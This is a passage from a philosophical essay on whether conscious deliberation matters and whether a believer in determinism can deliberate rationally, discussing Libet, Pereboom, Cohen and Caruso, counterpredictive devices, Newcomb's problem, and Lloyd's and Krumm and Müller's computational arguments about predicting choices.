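The evidence for conscious deliberation is less direct. Maoz and colleagues did not ask people when they became aware of deciding, partly because earlier work suggested that brain activity after a movement affects the answer. They say their study provides no positive evidence that consciousness is more involved in deliberate choices than in arbitrary ones. Participants were presumably conscious of the names they read and of what was at stake, but unconscious processing of the same information might have produced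 their choices by itself.

Libet's veto would give consciousness a role at the last moment, but unconscious brain activity might also precede the decision to veto, which would raise the original question again. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (Verschure, 2026) proposes instead that consciousness is too slow to apply a norm to an action while it is happening. On this account, consciousness reviews what the person has done and assigns credit or blame, which alters later choices. Someone who snaps at a colleague might regret it that evening and hold her tongue the next day. This is a theory, not an experimental finding, but it shows that conscious thought could affect what people do even if it never triggers a movement.

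The delays in Libet's experiment are short compared with most deliberation. Even if every conscious thought lags a third of a second behind the brain activity that gives rise to it, when the sick man thinks at breakfast about how much worse his cough has become and calls the doctor at noon, the thought comes hours before the call. That is early enough to influence him, though it doesn't prove that the thought did. To find out, researchers would have to remove his awareness of the reasons while leaving the rest of the weighing intact. If he still called the doctor in exactly the same circumstances, the call would have depended on the weighing but not on his awareness.

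## Whether someone who believes in determinism can deliberate rationally

Suppose the sick man's weighing of his options does cause his call to the doctor, and he knows it. If he also believes in determinism, he believes the past has already settled whether he will call. Several philosophers think he contradicts himself whenever he deliberates, because deliberating means treating several options as open and he believes only one is. This objection concerns his beliefs, so it would apply even if determinism were false.

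Deliberation-compatibilists hold that one can rationally deliberate while believing that one's actions are causally determined, and deliberation-incompatibilists deny this. Neither position requires a particular view of free will. Caruso, a free will sceptic, defends deliberation-compatibilism in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (2020).

### The charge of inconsistency

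Richard Taylor argued in the 1960s that a person who deliberates has to regard the choice as up to her, and that she could not do so if she thought it would result from earlier conditions she could not control. Peter van Inwagen argued in 1983 that deliberating about whether to do A or B shows that a person believes she can do either. This is why people don't deliberate about whether to fly to Mars. He concluded that rejecting free will condemns a person to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency".

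In Carl Ginet's version of the argument, a deliberator must believe that her choice is effective, and determinism would make all choices ineffective. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, replies that this uses "effective" in two ways. One of Ginet's examples of an ineffective choice is a prisoner's, which makes no difference to what happens. A determinist doesn't have to think her own choices are like that. If an effective choice is instead one that nothing has determined, Ginet still has to show that deliberators believe their choices are effective.

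The general charge also contains a logical mistake. A determinist believes that whatever she does, it is already determined that she will do it. It doesn't follow that she believes of any particular action that she is determined to do it, just as someone can believe that one of the tickets in a raffle will win without believing it of any particular ticket. While she is deliberating, she normally doesn't believe of either option that it is determined. But she needn't believe that it is undetermined either, just as someone who hasn't seen the forecast may believe neither that it will rain tomorrow nor that it will stay dry. Kapitan suspects that the charge appeals to people partly because they confuse not believing that an option is determined with believing that it is undetermined.

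### Openness as a matter of what one knows

Kapitan imagines a hiker who stops at a fork in the path and tells a companion that he can take either branch, depending on which he chooses, and that "as far as I can tell it is entirely up to me". Kapitan takes "as far as I can tell" literally. On his account, a person regards an action as open if he assumes that he would do it if and only if he chose to, and that nothing he believes settles whether he will.

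Cases like Nadia's show why the second assumption is needed. She walks into an ice cream shop knowing that she would eat chocolate if she chose to. But chocolate gives her a rash, she doesn't much like the taste, and she believes these facts will cause her not to choose it. Chocolate is therefore not an open option for her, and she considers the other 32 flavours.

Suppose she believes a local astrologer who says it is already determined that she won't choose one particular flavour of the 32, but doesn't say which. If deliberating required her to believe that every option was undetermined, she would have to leave without ice cream. Kapitan finds this unreasonable. She is hungry, she has likes and dislikes, she will get only what she chooses, and thinking about it is how she will choose well. A full determinist believes that 31 of the 32 flavours are already ruled out. As long as she can't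 tell which, she has the same reasons to think about what she wants.

The feeling that several options are open does not settle whether a determinist can deliberate rationally. Honma and Inarimori (2025), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, describe it as possibly a feeling that one could act differently in exactly the same conditions, that one would act differently if one wanted to, or that nothing one knows rules out any of the options. Only the first reading conflicts with determinism. Kapitan thought that experimental psychology might be needed to decide between such readings, but Honma and Inarimori conclude from a survey of the research that the experience is hard to investigate. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* points out that the third reading is useful whether or not people are free, because it can explain why they seem free if they are not and may describe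 what their freedom consists in if they are.

### Pereboom's two conditions

Derk Pereboom, building on work by Kapitan and Dana Nelkin, gives two conditions that a rational deliberator has to meet. In plain words, they are:

- **Openness:** she is not certain that she will take any one of her options, or that she won't. Taking each one is also consistent with everything she treats as settled, or at least she doesn't believe that it is inconsistent.
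- **Efficacy:** she believes of each option that if deliberating led her to judge it best, then under normal conditions she would take it on that basis.

Caruso's example of rational deliberation is deciding one morning what to wear, in view of the weather, what he would be doing and whom he might see. Suppose the choice was between a blue shirt and a white one. He met the openness condition because he was not certain which shirt he would pick, and nothing he took as settled, such as the forecast, ruled out either shirt. He met the efficacy condition because he believed that if he judged the blue shirt best he would put it on, and believed the same for the white one. As a determinist, he also believed that the past had already ruled out one of them. That belief is consistent with the others because he didn't know which one it was.

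If he had known that the blue shirt was in the wash, wearing it would not have been open to him. The efficacy condition excludes a different kind of case. Taylor described a soldier who knows that his commanders have posted the day's orders about carrying arms, and that he must obey them, but who has not read them yet. As far as he knows, he may end up armed or unarmed today. He still can't sensibly deliberate about whether to arm himself, because his conclusion will make no difference.

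Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, argues that the efficacy condition requires too much belief. In one example, James is deciding which of two streets to take to work. He doesn't believe that either is clear, but he assumes it in order to decide, which is not irrational. It is enough that he doesn't believe his choice would fail. This amendment seems right, and it makes the condition easier for a determinist to meet.

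### Two doors, one locked

In van Inwagen's best-known case, a man is in a room with two doors. He believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. Almost everyone agrees that he can't rationally deliberate about which door to leave by. Nelkin observes that he can still deliberate about which handle to jiggle.

The openness condition alone wrongly counts the man's deliberation as rational, because leaving by either door is consistent with everything he knows. A determinist also seems to see every choice this way, with only one option open and no way to tell which. If the man's deliberation is irrational because one option is closed, then the determinist's must be irrational too.

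The efficacy condition explains the case differently:

| | If he judged the left door best, would he leave by it? | If he judged the right door best, would he leave by it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Left door locked** | No | Yes |
| **Right door locked** | Yes | No |
| **Both unlocked, choice determined** | Yes | Yes |

The man knows he is in one of the first two situations, so he knows one of the answers is no. A determinist in a room with two unlocked doors is in the third situation. It may be determined that he will judge the left door best and leave by it, but if he judged the right door best, he would leave by that one. So, unlike the man with a locked door, he can believe that his deliberation will decide the matter.

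Levy (2006), in *Determinist deliberations*, thinks that deliberation-compatibilists must show both that the determinist's beliefs are consistent and that believing in determinism does not put great psychological strain on people when they deliberate. A theory that its supporters had to put out of their minds every time they made a decision would be hard to live with, even if it was consistent.

Levy's own case is meant to meet both demands. Sally is in a room with one locked door and one unlocked door. She doesn't know which is which, but she knows that the unlocked door is the one an infallible alien predictor foresaw she would choose. According to Levy, she can deliberate because which door she goes through depends on the outcome of her deliberation. If he is right, a locked door does not by itself prevent deliberation. His argument assumes that the other door would have been unlocked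 if she had been going to choose it, and philosophers disagree about how to reason when a prediction is linked to a choice. Sally's case is therefore less secure than that of the ordinary determinist, who faces no locked door. Whether determinists feel strain is a psychological question that a thought experiment can't settle.

In a reply to Levy, Pećnjak and Anić (2026) argue in *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation* that Sally doesn't need to deliberate, since she could grab either handle and find that door unlocked. That is true if she only wants to get out. But suppose the left door leads to a garden and the right to a meeting she would rather avoid. If she grabs a handle without thinking, she may end up in the meeting.

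Pećnjak and Anić also defend a stronger claim, that if determinism is true nobody ever deliberates. They define deliberation as an active process that the agent controls, and argue that in a deterministic world the initial state and the laws of nature control it instead. But a determined process can be active in the ordinary sense, in which picking up a cup of coffee is active and a heartbeat is not. If control also requires the agent to start a chain of causes that nothing earlier fixes, the objection is about whether she is the source of what she does. The argument also doesn't show that believing in determinism is an obstacle to deliberation, since on their account a determinist in an undetermined world could deliberate, though her belief would be false.

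### What the efficacy condition takes for granted

The last row of the table depends on what would happen if the man made a judgement that the past and the laws rule out. Pruss (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory and Determinism*, uses causal decision theory, in which a rational agent picks the action with the best expected effects. On Pruss's reading, deciding means estimating how good each action would be, given everything causally upstream of the choice. If those facts fix the choice, they are inconsistent with any other action, so no other action has a value to estimate. Pruss concludes that someone who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate.

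This is a difficulty for the theory if it requires people to hold the entire past fixed. It is less clear why people would have to do that, since the traveller's phone compares journeys without doing so. Decision theorists are still working on the problem. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, credits a 2021 proposal by Sandgren and Williamson with handling predetermined choices, but doubts that it gives the results its supporters want in other cases.

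Chevarie-Cossette thinks the efficacy condition relies on an unstated assumption about the word "can". He first argues that the charge of inconsistency could apply only to people who believe they never have real alternatives, whom he calls leeway sceptics. A determinist may also be a compatibilist who thinks, rightly or wrongly, that people can do otherwise even if their actions are determined. Such a person has no reason to think that her options are closed.

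He argues that leeway sceptics can't deliberate in a fully rational way, because deliberation aims at a decision and nobody can rationally decide to do what she believes she can't do. "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot" is a very odd thing to say. Skye, a leeway sceptic, is choosing between a run and a swim, and believes that she can't do one of them. If she decides to run, she may infer that she will run and therefore that she can. But until she draws that inference, she has decided to do something that, for all she knows, she can't do. The problem is worse if she promises to visit her mother in a fortnight and suspects that she won't go, because as a sceptic she must then suspect that she can't.

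Skye could reply that she needs to believe only that she will run if she decides to. Chevarie-Cossette answers that this amounts to defining "can run" as "would run if she decided to". In that sense she can also swim, so she has alternatives and her scepticism is false. She might say that she accepts this modest ability and denies only the stronger one that freedom requires. He calls that ad hoc because, if people have any freedom, they exercise it when they deliberate.

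It doesn't seem ad hoc if Skye explains what she means. "I'll go for a run, though for all I know the past has already settled that I won't" sounds pedantic, but it isn't odd in the way the sentence about swimming is. It is close to "I'll go for a run, God willing", and Chevarie-Cossette himself thinks that people make nearly all their decisions with a proviso like this. Unlike the person who says she will swim though she can't, Skye doesn't expect to fail if she tries.

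### Betty and the two buttons

Widerker (2019), in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, calls Pereboom's defence the most sophisticated available but argues that it fails. He objects that Pereboom has no explanation of the relevant difference between a situation in which deliberating would be irrational and one in which deliberation-compatibilists consider it appropriate. An explanation does seem available for the two doors, since only the man with a locked door knows that his judgement might not take effect. That explanation would be inadequate if deliberating could still be irrational for someone who met both of Pereboom's conditions.

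Cohen, in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, describes a woman, Betty, who is supposed to be in exactly that position. Betty can press a left button, which gives her $1,000, or a right button, which gives $1,000 to Oxfam. She has debts, but she knows the money would help people far worse off than she is. She also believes that a team of neuroscientists has already tossed a coin to settle which button she will press, but she doesn't know how it landed. They will bring about the result by briefly strengthening or weakening her selfishness while she deliberates, without changing her judgement about what she has most reason to do.

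| | She judges it best to give the money | She judges it best to keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfishness strengthened** | She keeps it | She keeps it |
| **Selfishness weakened** | She gives it | She gives it |

Betty meets the openness condition because she has no idea which button she will press. Cohen argues that she also meets the efficacy condition, which covers only what would happen "under normal conditions". Pereboom included that phrase to allow for weakness of will, since people can rationally deliberate while suspecting they won't do what they judge best. Betty can believe both that her judgement would normally take effect and that conditions today aren't normal.

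To show that she nevertheless can't deliberate rationally, Cohen relies on a principle he calls Causal Influence. It applies to someone who believes all of the following:

1. Another agent will do one of two things, and not both.
2. She cannot causally contribute to either.
3. One of them, together with the laws of nature, is causally sufficient for a certain event.
4. The other, together with the laws, is causally sufficient for that event not to occur.

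According to the principle, she can't rationally deliberate about whether to permit the event. Cohen supports it with the case of Alex, who is watching live billiards on television. If the player strikes the cue ball to the left, the 14 ball will go in, and if he strikes it to the right, the 7 ball will. Alex can't influence the player, and he obviously can't deliberate about which ball to allow into a pocket. Betty can't influence the neuroscientists either, and what they do is sufficient for her pressing one button or the other.

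Cohen then changes what Betty believes in three steps. In the second case, she believes that neuroscientists programmed her at the start of her life to press the button that the coin selected. In the third, she believes that her community's training shaped her reasoning so that she is causally determined to press one of the buttons. In the fourth, she believes in determinism and that she had a normal upbringing. Cohen finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so if she can't deliberate rationally in the first, she can't in the fourth. He modelled the sequence on Pereboom's four-case argument about moral responsibility and thinks either both arguments succeed or both fail.

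### Caruso's answer

Caruso thinks Betty can deliberate rationally in all four cases. Alex plays no part in what happens on the billiard table, whereas Betty plays a part in what happens because her decision to press a button will cause her to press it. Caruso proposes that the control needed for deliberation requires only that the causal chain pass through the agent's own capacities for deciding and that the action result from her decision.

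Cohen foresaw such a reply. He concedes that adding "unless the event concerns a decision of her own" to his principle would let Betty deliberate while still excluding Alex. He finds the exception ad hoc but doesn't expect his opponents to agree, and he describes the result as a stalemate.

Caruso's exception is better motivated than Cohen allows. Unlike an ordinary deliberator, Alex can't influence the player and isn't involved in anything that happens afterwards. Cohen's principle uses only the first feature, but a single case with both features can't show which of them rules out deliberation. Caruso has a good reason to choose the second, because deliberation is supposed to affect what the deliberator does, and Alex's thoughts can't affect the billiards at all.

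Caruso's answer works less well for Betty's first case, in which the scientists leave her judgement alone but make it irrelevant. She has a 50 percent chance of keeping the money whether she judges it best to keep it or to give it away. This differs from ordinary weakness of will. Cohen compares her to Brian, who is supervising a children's party and wonders whether to help a friend move furniture later, knowing that he may be too fed up by then to do what he thinks best. Brian's judgement still affects the chance that he helps, raising it from, say, 10 percent to 70 percent. Betty's judgement doesn't change the odds, and in that respect she is like the man with the locked door. She meets the efficacy condition only on a technicality, so one could reasonably say that she can't rationally deliberate about which button to press.

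This doesn't extend to ordinary determinism. Cohen intends the four cases to be alike in what would have happened if things had gone slightly differently. If they are, Betty's judgement is irrelevant in the fourth case too, but a determinist doesn't believe her own judgement is irrelevant to her choices. If Betty's judgement does matter in the fourth case, that case differs relevantly from the first. The difference doesn't depend on whether other people control her, so it avoids Cohen's objection to some of his critics, that it would be strange if Betty could deliberate as soon as she learned that the neuroscientists were unconscious zombies.

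Cohen could repair the first case by having the scientists manipulate Betty's judgement, making Oxfam's claim seem stronger or weaker to her depending on the coin. She would then press whichever button she judged best. Betty might well find this insulting, but her weighing would now decide where the money went, and if she stopped weighing and pressed neither button, nobody would get anything. Caruso's answer is convincing here, although some people will still share Nelkin's intuition about a similar case, that a person who knows she is being manipulated can't deliberate.

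Caruso also denies that the two four-case arguments must both succeed or both fail. He accepts Pereboom's argument that manipulation and determinism both rule out basic desert, but thinks that deserving blame requires more control than deliberating does. Pereboom holds both views too. The *Precis of Derk Perebooms Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* quotes him as saying that his scepticism is "wholly compatible with rational deliberation".

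### Who has to prove what

Caruso offers his own case as proof that a determinist can deliberate rationally. He says he deliberated rationally about what to wear one morning while believing in determinism, and that he is surer of both facts than of any philosophical argument against them. His opponents can reply that, because he believed in determinism, he wasn't deliberating rationally. The example shows only that determinists deliberate, which neither side doubted.

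Kapitan points out that a determinist who deliberates is inconsistent only if she holds two conflicting beliefs. She admits believing in determinism but denies believing that her choices are undetermined. Her accusers have to infer that second belief from her behaviour, which makes just as much sense if she believes only that she doesn't yet know what she will do and that her thinking will affect it. Kapitan says that philosophers should not accuse people of inconsistency lightly, and he puts the burden of proof on those who do.

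Cohen's argument doesn't settle whether someone who believes in determinism can deliberate rationally, because it needs two further assumptions. One is that determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise, and he admits that his conclusion would be extremely difficult to defend without it. The other is that a rational deliberator has no false beliefs about whether it does. Chevarie-Cossette objects that false beliefs can be rational. For example, the ancient physician Galen could deliberate rationally about whether to bleed a patient, even though he was wrong to think that bleeding might help.

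Deliberation-compatibilists did need to explain the case of the two doors, and the efficacy condition does so. They still need to define "normal conditions" more precisely, so that the efficacy condition excludes people like Betty, whose judgement makes no difference, but not everyone who is sometimes weak-willed.

Even if Cohen is right that determinists cannot deliberate rationally, they would lose less than this suggests. He expects people who discovered that determinism was true to keep weighing reasons for the actions that were possible as far as they knew, and to keep doing what they justifiably believed would make the world better. He denies only that this would count as rational deliberation.

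## Whether a prediction makes deliberation pointless

A determinist can deliberate because she doesn't know which of her options she will take. A reliable prediction seems to threaten her ability to deliberate. If someone could calculate from last year's state of the world that the shopper will pick the low-sugar cereal, the shopper might conclude that comparing the boxes is pointless. Whether she would be right depends partly on whether she hears the prediction before she chooses, because hearing it can affect her choice.

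### Predictions the agent is told

Suppose a box has a red lamp and a green lamp, and when someone enters a prediction of which lamp will light, the box lights the other one. Philosophers call this a counterpredictive device. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) points out that such devices are easy to build and compatible with determinism.

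Suppose that, in a deterministic universe, Laplace's all-knowing intelligence has to enter a prediction into the box. The prediction ought to be right, because the intelligence can calculate everything that will happen, but it also has to be wrong, because the box will light the other lamp. This is the paradox of predictability. Donald MacKay wrote about the logic of predicting one's own choices in 1960, and Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that counterpredictive behaviour limits prediction even if determinism is true. In Scriven's version, the predictor doesn't announce the prediction. The device has the same information as the predictor, simulates the predictor's calculation and does the opposite, so the result may depend on which of them calculates faster. If the predictor has to announce the prediction, speed no longer matters.

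An announced prediction is right only if it matches what the system does after receiving it. A system with two options can respond to an announcement in four ways:

| | Told "red" | Told "green" | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always red** | Red | Red | "Red" |
| **Always green** | Green | Green | "Green" |
| **Does as predicted** | Red | Green | Either |
| **Does the opposite** | Green | Red | Neither |

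All four are deterministic. The box is in the last row, where no announcement matches the result, and knowing more physics would not produce one that does. An onlooker who sees someone enter "red" can still predict with certainty that the green lamp will light. The intelligence could also predict this if it wrote "green" on paper and kept the paper away from the box. It fails only when it has to enter its prediction into the box. As Ismael explains, it would then have to predict its own prediction, revise the prediction accordingly, and so on without end.

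People can respond in any of the four ways. If the shopper is allergic to the nuts in one of the cereals, she will buy the other whatever her husband predicts. If his prediction annoys her, she may buy the one he didn't name. In either case she still makes the decision, with his prediction as one more thing to consider. The same is true of the freshman whom Julius imagined looking at photographs of his future house in Texas. He could take them as a reason to avoid Texas, so the photographs can be accurate only if seeing them doesn't make him stay away.

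### What the paradox shows about determinism

Ismael argues that determinism does not imply that anything inside the universe could predict everything in it. Only the state of the whole world fixes the future, so however many facts a predictor collects, something it hasn't counted could always interfere. Ismael adds that in a universe governed by special relativity, no one is ever in a position to say that everything needed to fix a later event has already happened.

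Ismael also concludes that when a prediction affects what it predicts, it can make itself false, but it can also be guaranteed to be true. If someone asks a machine, "What answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays will be correct. Ismael thinks a decision resembles this answer. The shopper can't be mistaken in concluding "I'll take this one", because drawing that conclusion is how she decides. This is also why she can't find out what she will decide by waiting, since there will be nothing to find out until she decides.

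Ismael (2016) suggests in an earlier chapter, *The Paradox of Predictability*, that people's actions are free in a concrete, practical sense because people can act against any prediction they hear. They really do have this ability, even if determinism is true. But the box with two lamps has it too, and hardly anyone would call the box free.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, replies that the paradox shows nothing about determinism and helps neither side, though Syrakos would like libertarianism to be true. In one of his examples, a row of dominoes is about to fall, and a player has to predict whether the last one will go down. A heavy block can stand in either of two slots, only one of which lets it prop up the last domino. Under the rules, the player predicts a fall by putting the block in the propping slot, and predicts that the domino will stay up by putting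 it in the other slot. The player knows all the laws of this small world and its starting state, but still can't give a correct answer.

Without the word "predict", the instruction is to make the domino either fall while the block is propping it up or stay up without support, and neither can happen. According to Syrakos, the puzzle arises because people attach a meaning to the block's position, and nothing in physics guarantees that an action will be compatible with the meaning people have agreed on. The player can't win because the dominoes behave deterministically.

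Syrakos is right about the source of the difficulty. The player fails even with complete knowledge, so limits on what a predictor can know are not needed to explain why announced predictions fail. Those limits may still explain why nothing inside the universe could be a Laplacean intelligence, but that argument relies on the physics of space and time and does not depend on counterpredictive devices. None of this affects Ismael's comparison between decisions and self-fulfilling answers.

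Some philosophers want a deeper explanation. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst accepts that announcing a correct prediction to a working device is logically impossible, but finds this mysterious from the predictor's point of view. If you are going to meet such a device next week, that future meeting seems to prevent you from knowing the laws and the initial state today and working out what follows. Dorst's solution is that laws of nature are patterns in the whole history of the universe, including its future, so no one can be sure of knowing all the laws before that history ends. This view of laws may be right, but it is a large assumption to make just to explain why no one can carry out contradictory instructions.

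### Predictions the agent is not told

If the husband writes his guess on a piece of paper and keeps it in his pocket, the shopper can't defy it. Her weighing still isn't pointless, because he guessed the low-sugar cereal based on how much she cares about sugar. If she had cared more about price, he would have written something else.

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A woman can take either a closed box or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. Yesterday a very reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he predicted that she would take only that one, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. She knows all this but doesn't know what he predicted.

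Suppose he is right 90 percent of the time, whichever choice people make. Of those who take only the closed box, 90 percent find the million, so they average $900,000. Only 10 percent of those who take both boxes find it, so they average $101,000. Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by how good the news of having done it would be, conclude that she should take only the closed box. They would say the same for any predictor who was right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

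Causal decision theorists, who look only at an act's effects, reply that the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and that in either case she will be $1,000 better off if she takes both. The same "in either case" reasoning was sound for the gambler's lucky charm but unsound for the sick man's doctor. Her choice is like the charm in that it has no effect on which case she is in, but like the doctor in that people who act one way usually do much better than people who act the other way. Causal theorists often grant that people who take one box tend to leave richer, but say this is because the predictor has decided to reward irrational people.

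A third group, which includes Yudkowsky, focuses on how the predictor gets his answer. If he scanned her brain and ran a copy of her reasoning, the same procedure produced both his prediction and her choice. The group argues that she should therefore ask which result of that procedure would be best, and that the answer is to take one box.

Decision theorists haven't settled who is right, but none of these positions implies that she may as well not think. If the predictor ran a copy of her reasoning, the contents of the closed box depended on how she reasons. If he used something cruder, such as a questionnaire about her attitude to risk, the contents depended less closely on her reasoning, but her deliberation still determines how many boxes she takes. Levy's case of Sally, in which the unlocked door is the one an alien foresaw she would choose, has a similar structure. A hidden prediction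 would show that deliberation was pointless only if the prediction would have been accurate however the person deliberated. That person would then be much like the snakebite victim, for whom every decision led to the same outcome.

### Whether a predictor can take a shortcut

Several writers have tried to base freedom on the difficulty of making such predictions. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram observed that only some processes have shortcuts. If a counter starts at 5 and goes up by 2 at each step, we can calculate that it will reach 2,005 after 1,000 steps without counting through them. Astronomers can calculate the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find out its result without, in effect, going through every step.

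Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its neighbours. Some of these rules produce patterns so complicated that they seem to follow no rule. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram strongly suspects that the brain is irreducible in this way, and believes that this irreducibility produces the apparent freedom of the will. He emphasises that such complexity needs no outside randomness, so a fully deterministic brain could have it.

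This is an unproven suspicion about brains. The book gives no exact definition of irreducibility. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed one, on which a function is irreducible if any efficient way of computing its *n*th value has to compute essentially all the earlier values too. Krumm and Müller point out in *Free Agency and Determinism* (2023) that it is unclear how many functions meet that definition. Even if the brain's computation is irreducible, many particular choices could be easy to predict. In the charity experiment by Maoz and colleagues, someone who had seen a participant's ratings could have predicted nearly all the easy choices about real donations without simulating any neurons.

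### Lloyd's diagonal argument

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a proof in place of a suspicion. Lloyd (2012), in *A Turing Test for Free Will*, adapts Alan Turing's argument that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Lloyd treats a decider as a program that receives a description of a question and answers yes, answers no, or runs forever without answering. In outline, the argument goes like this:

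1. Suppose there is a universal predictor, a program that takes any decider and any question and always correctly reports "yes", "no" or "never answers".
2. Use it to build a contrarian decider. When the contrarian receives the description of a decider, it runs the predictor to find out what that decider would answer if it received its own description.
3. If the predictor reports "yes", the contrarian answers no. Otherwise it answers yes.
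4. Give the contrarian its own description. The predictor now reports what the contrarian will answer, and the contrarian does something else.
5. So the predictor is wrong about the contrarian, and no universal predictor exists.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because of how it looks in a table. In this made-up example, each decider receives the descriptions of deciders 1, 2 and 3 in turn:

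| | Description of 1 | Description of 2 | Description of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decider 1** | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| **Decider 2** | No | **No** | Yes |
| **Decider 3** | Yes | Yes | **Never answers** |
| **Contrarian** | No | Yes | Yes |

The contrarian differs from each listed decider somewhere on the diagonal, so it can't be on the list, however long the list is. But if the predictor were a program, the contrarian would be a program too, and a list of all deciders would have to include it.

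This version depends on deciders that may run forever. Someone can find out what a decider will have done after a million steps by running it for a million steps. Syrakos gives the example of a deterministic and immortal person. It might be impossible to calculate in a finite time whether he will ever start smoking, but it is possible to calculate whether he will be smoking in a century. Most real decisions have deadlines, so the result about unlimited time has little bearing on them.

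Lloyd therefore also considers deciders with a time limit, for which a general method of prediction does exist. Suppose a predictor could always report within 900 steps what any decider will answer within 1,000. A contrarian given its own description could run this predictor on itself, spend another 50 steps reversing the report, and answer after 950, making the predictor wrong, as before. Using a more exact version of this reasoning, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns developed, Lloyd concludes that any general method for telling what deciders will do within a time *T* must sometimes take longer than *T*.

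The theorem is about general methods, meaning ones that work for every decider, and its proof uses deciders built around the predictor to do the opposite of what it predicts, much like the box with two lamps. Particular deciders can be easy to predict. Anyone who knows that the traveller values her time at between 0.10 and 1.00 a minute can tell, without doing the phone's multiplication and addition, that it will pick the bus. The proof doesn't show that a shopper is any harder to predict than the phone.

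Lloyd applies the result to people's predictions of their own decisions. In general, a decider can't know what she will decide without going through a process at least as involved as deciding. Lloyd argues that this unpredictability gives people the impression that they have free will. He also proposes a test that identifies deciders who would tend to believe they are free, whether or not their world is deterministic.

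Ismael calls this argument peculiar. Even if a woman could simulate her own decision very quickly, she could look at the result and do the opposite, so the lack of a shortcut isn't what prevents her from knowing what she will decide. This is a good objection when she can see the result in time to act on it. Lloyd's theorem also covers predictions that the decider never sees. Ismael's explanation doesn't apply to those, but they have little to do with how free people feel.

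Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, raised a more general objection against Wolfram, that a person's will isn't necessarily free just because it appears to be. Krumm and Müller, who quote him, accept the criticism and apply it to both approaches. Wolfram comes close to conceding it, writing that in practice people think a system is free mainly because they can't readily predict it. A chaotic billiard ball is also very hard to predict. Difficulty of prediction might explain why people seem free to themselves and to others, but we would need a further argument to connect it with anything they do or control.

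### John the cook and the computer in the safe

The physicists Marius Krumm and Markus Müller try to supply that argument. They imagine an emotional cook called John who chooses each morning among thousands of breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One evening, scientists scan his apartment, including his brain, in perfect detail. They load the data into a computer, lock it in a safe and let it simulate the night. The simulation correctly predicts that John will make the omelette.

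The scientists might now tell John that his feelings that morning made no difference, because what happened in the safe depended only on how things stood the evening before. They could show him the result in advance if the computer finished before breakfast, or open the safe in front of him if it finished a week later. Krumm and Müller argue that the delay is irrelevant, because the scientists' reasoning is equally good or bad whenever the computer finishes. They therefore set aside the question of speed, which Wolfram and Lloyd emphasise.

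Krumm and Müller ask instead whether the simulation had to include something corresponding to John's thoughts and feelings. If the computer could get the answer by completely unrelated means, John may be right to worry. But perhaps every successful simulation has to "think about John's late wife" in some sense. If John is the pattern of thoughts and feelings in his brain, rather than the particular matter that carries it, then the computer in the safe contained another instance of John. In that case, the scientists had to run his reasoning to get their answer. Krumm and Müller call this property "computational sourcehood".

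Their conjecture concerns universal machines, which can run any program from a description of it, as ordinary computers can if we ignore limits on memory. It says that there is a large class of programs for which every universal machine, on most inputs, must go through exact copies of the program's successive states in some form. They show that a standard textbook machine does this. Let *C*(*t*) be the complete state of a program after *t* steps, and *U*(*s*) the state of the universal machine after *s* steps. Then, in simplified notation,

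*C*(*t*) = *φ*(*U*(*τ*(*t*)))

Here *τ*(*t*) is the moment when the machine finishes simulating step *t*, and *φ* is a simple rule for working out the program's state from the machine's state. The machine's run therefore contains each step of the program, in order.

The difficulty is to show that every universal machine must work like this, and Krumm and Müller find several obstacles:

- **Wasteful programs.** One program responds to an input of length *n* by calculating the 2ⁿth prime number, discarding it and producing no output. A universal machine could recognise this program and stop at once. The conjecture therefore can't cover all programs, and nobody has exactly defined the class it should cover.
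- **Powerful reading rules.** Suppose the rule *φ* can be any calculation. Then a machine that does nothing but count its own steps "contains" every program, because the rule can take the number of steps and run the program itself. Requiring the rule to be fast does not exclude this trick.
- **Encryption.** A universal machine could scramble the memory of the program it is simulating, except for the part in use. It would still carry out every step, but no simple rule could read the program's full state off the machine.

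The counting machine raises the same problem as Putnam's rock, which seemed to compute anything if someone was free to label its states afterwards. Like Chalmers, Krumm and Müller respond by looking for a match of structure, proposing that similar states of the program should correspond to similar states of the machine. The rule for the counting machine fails this test, since changing one symbol in the program's state can require an enormous change in the count. But they have no satisfactory general definition of "similar", and their argument from encryption is informal and rests on three assumptions. They say they have not fully answered whether a sensible definition of computational sourcehood is possible. This matters by their own standard, because they think that when an idea can't be formalised, that is often a sign that it does not hold up.

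Even a proof about universal machines would not automatically apply to John, because predicting only him doesn't require a machine that can run every program. In principle, a predictor could use a gigantic table that listed John's breakfast for each possible state of the apartment, much as a program can play noughts and crosses by looking up its moves. Using the table would not require going through John's thoughts, although compiling it might have.

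John would not need to worry about the table, however, because a shortcut to predicting his choice doesn't show that his thoughts had no effect on it. Suppose a neighbour has noticed that John always makes the omelette on his wedding anniversary. She can predict it from a calendar, which contains nothing like grief. John still makes the omelette because he is thinking of his wife, and he would have made something else if he had forgotten the date. Similarly, the phone still picks the bus by comparing journeys, even if an onlooker can predict "bus" by a shortcut. Computational sourcehood would be a striking fact about prediction, and it would answer anyone who thinks a perfect predictor must have bypassed John's reasoning, but the claim that his reasoning produces his breakfast doesn't depend on it.

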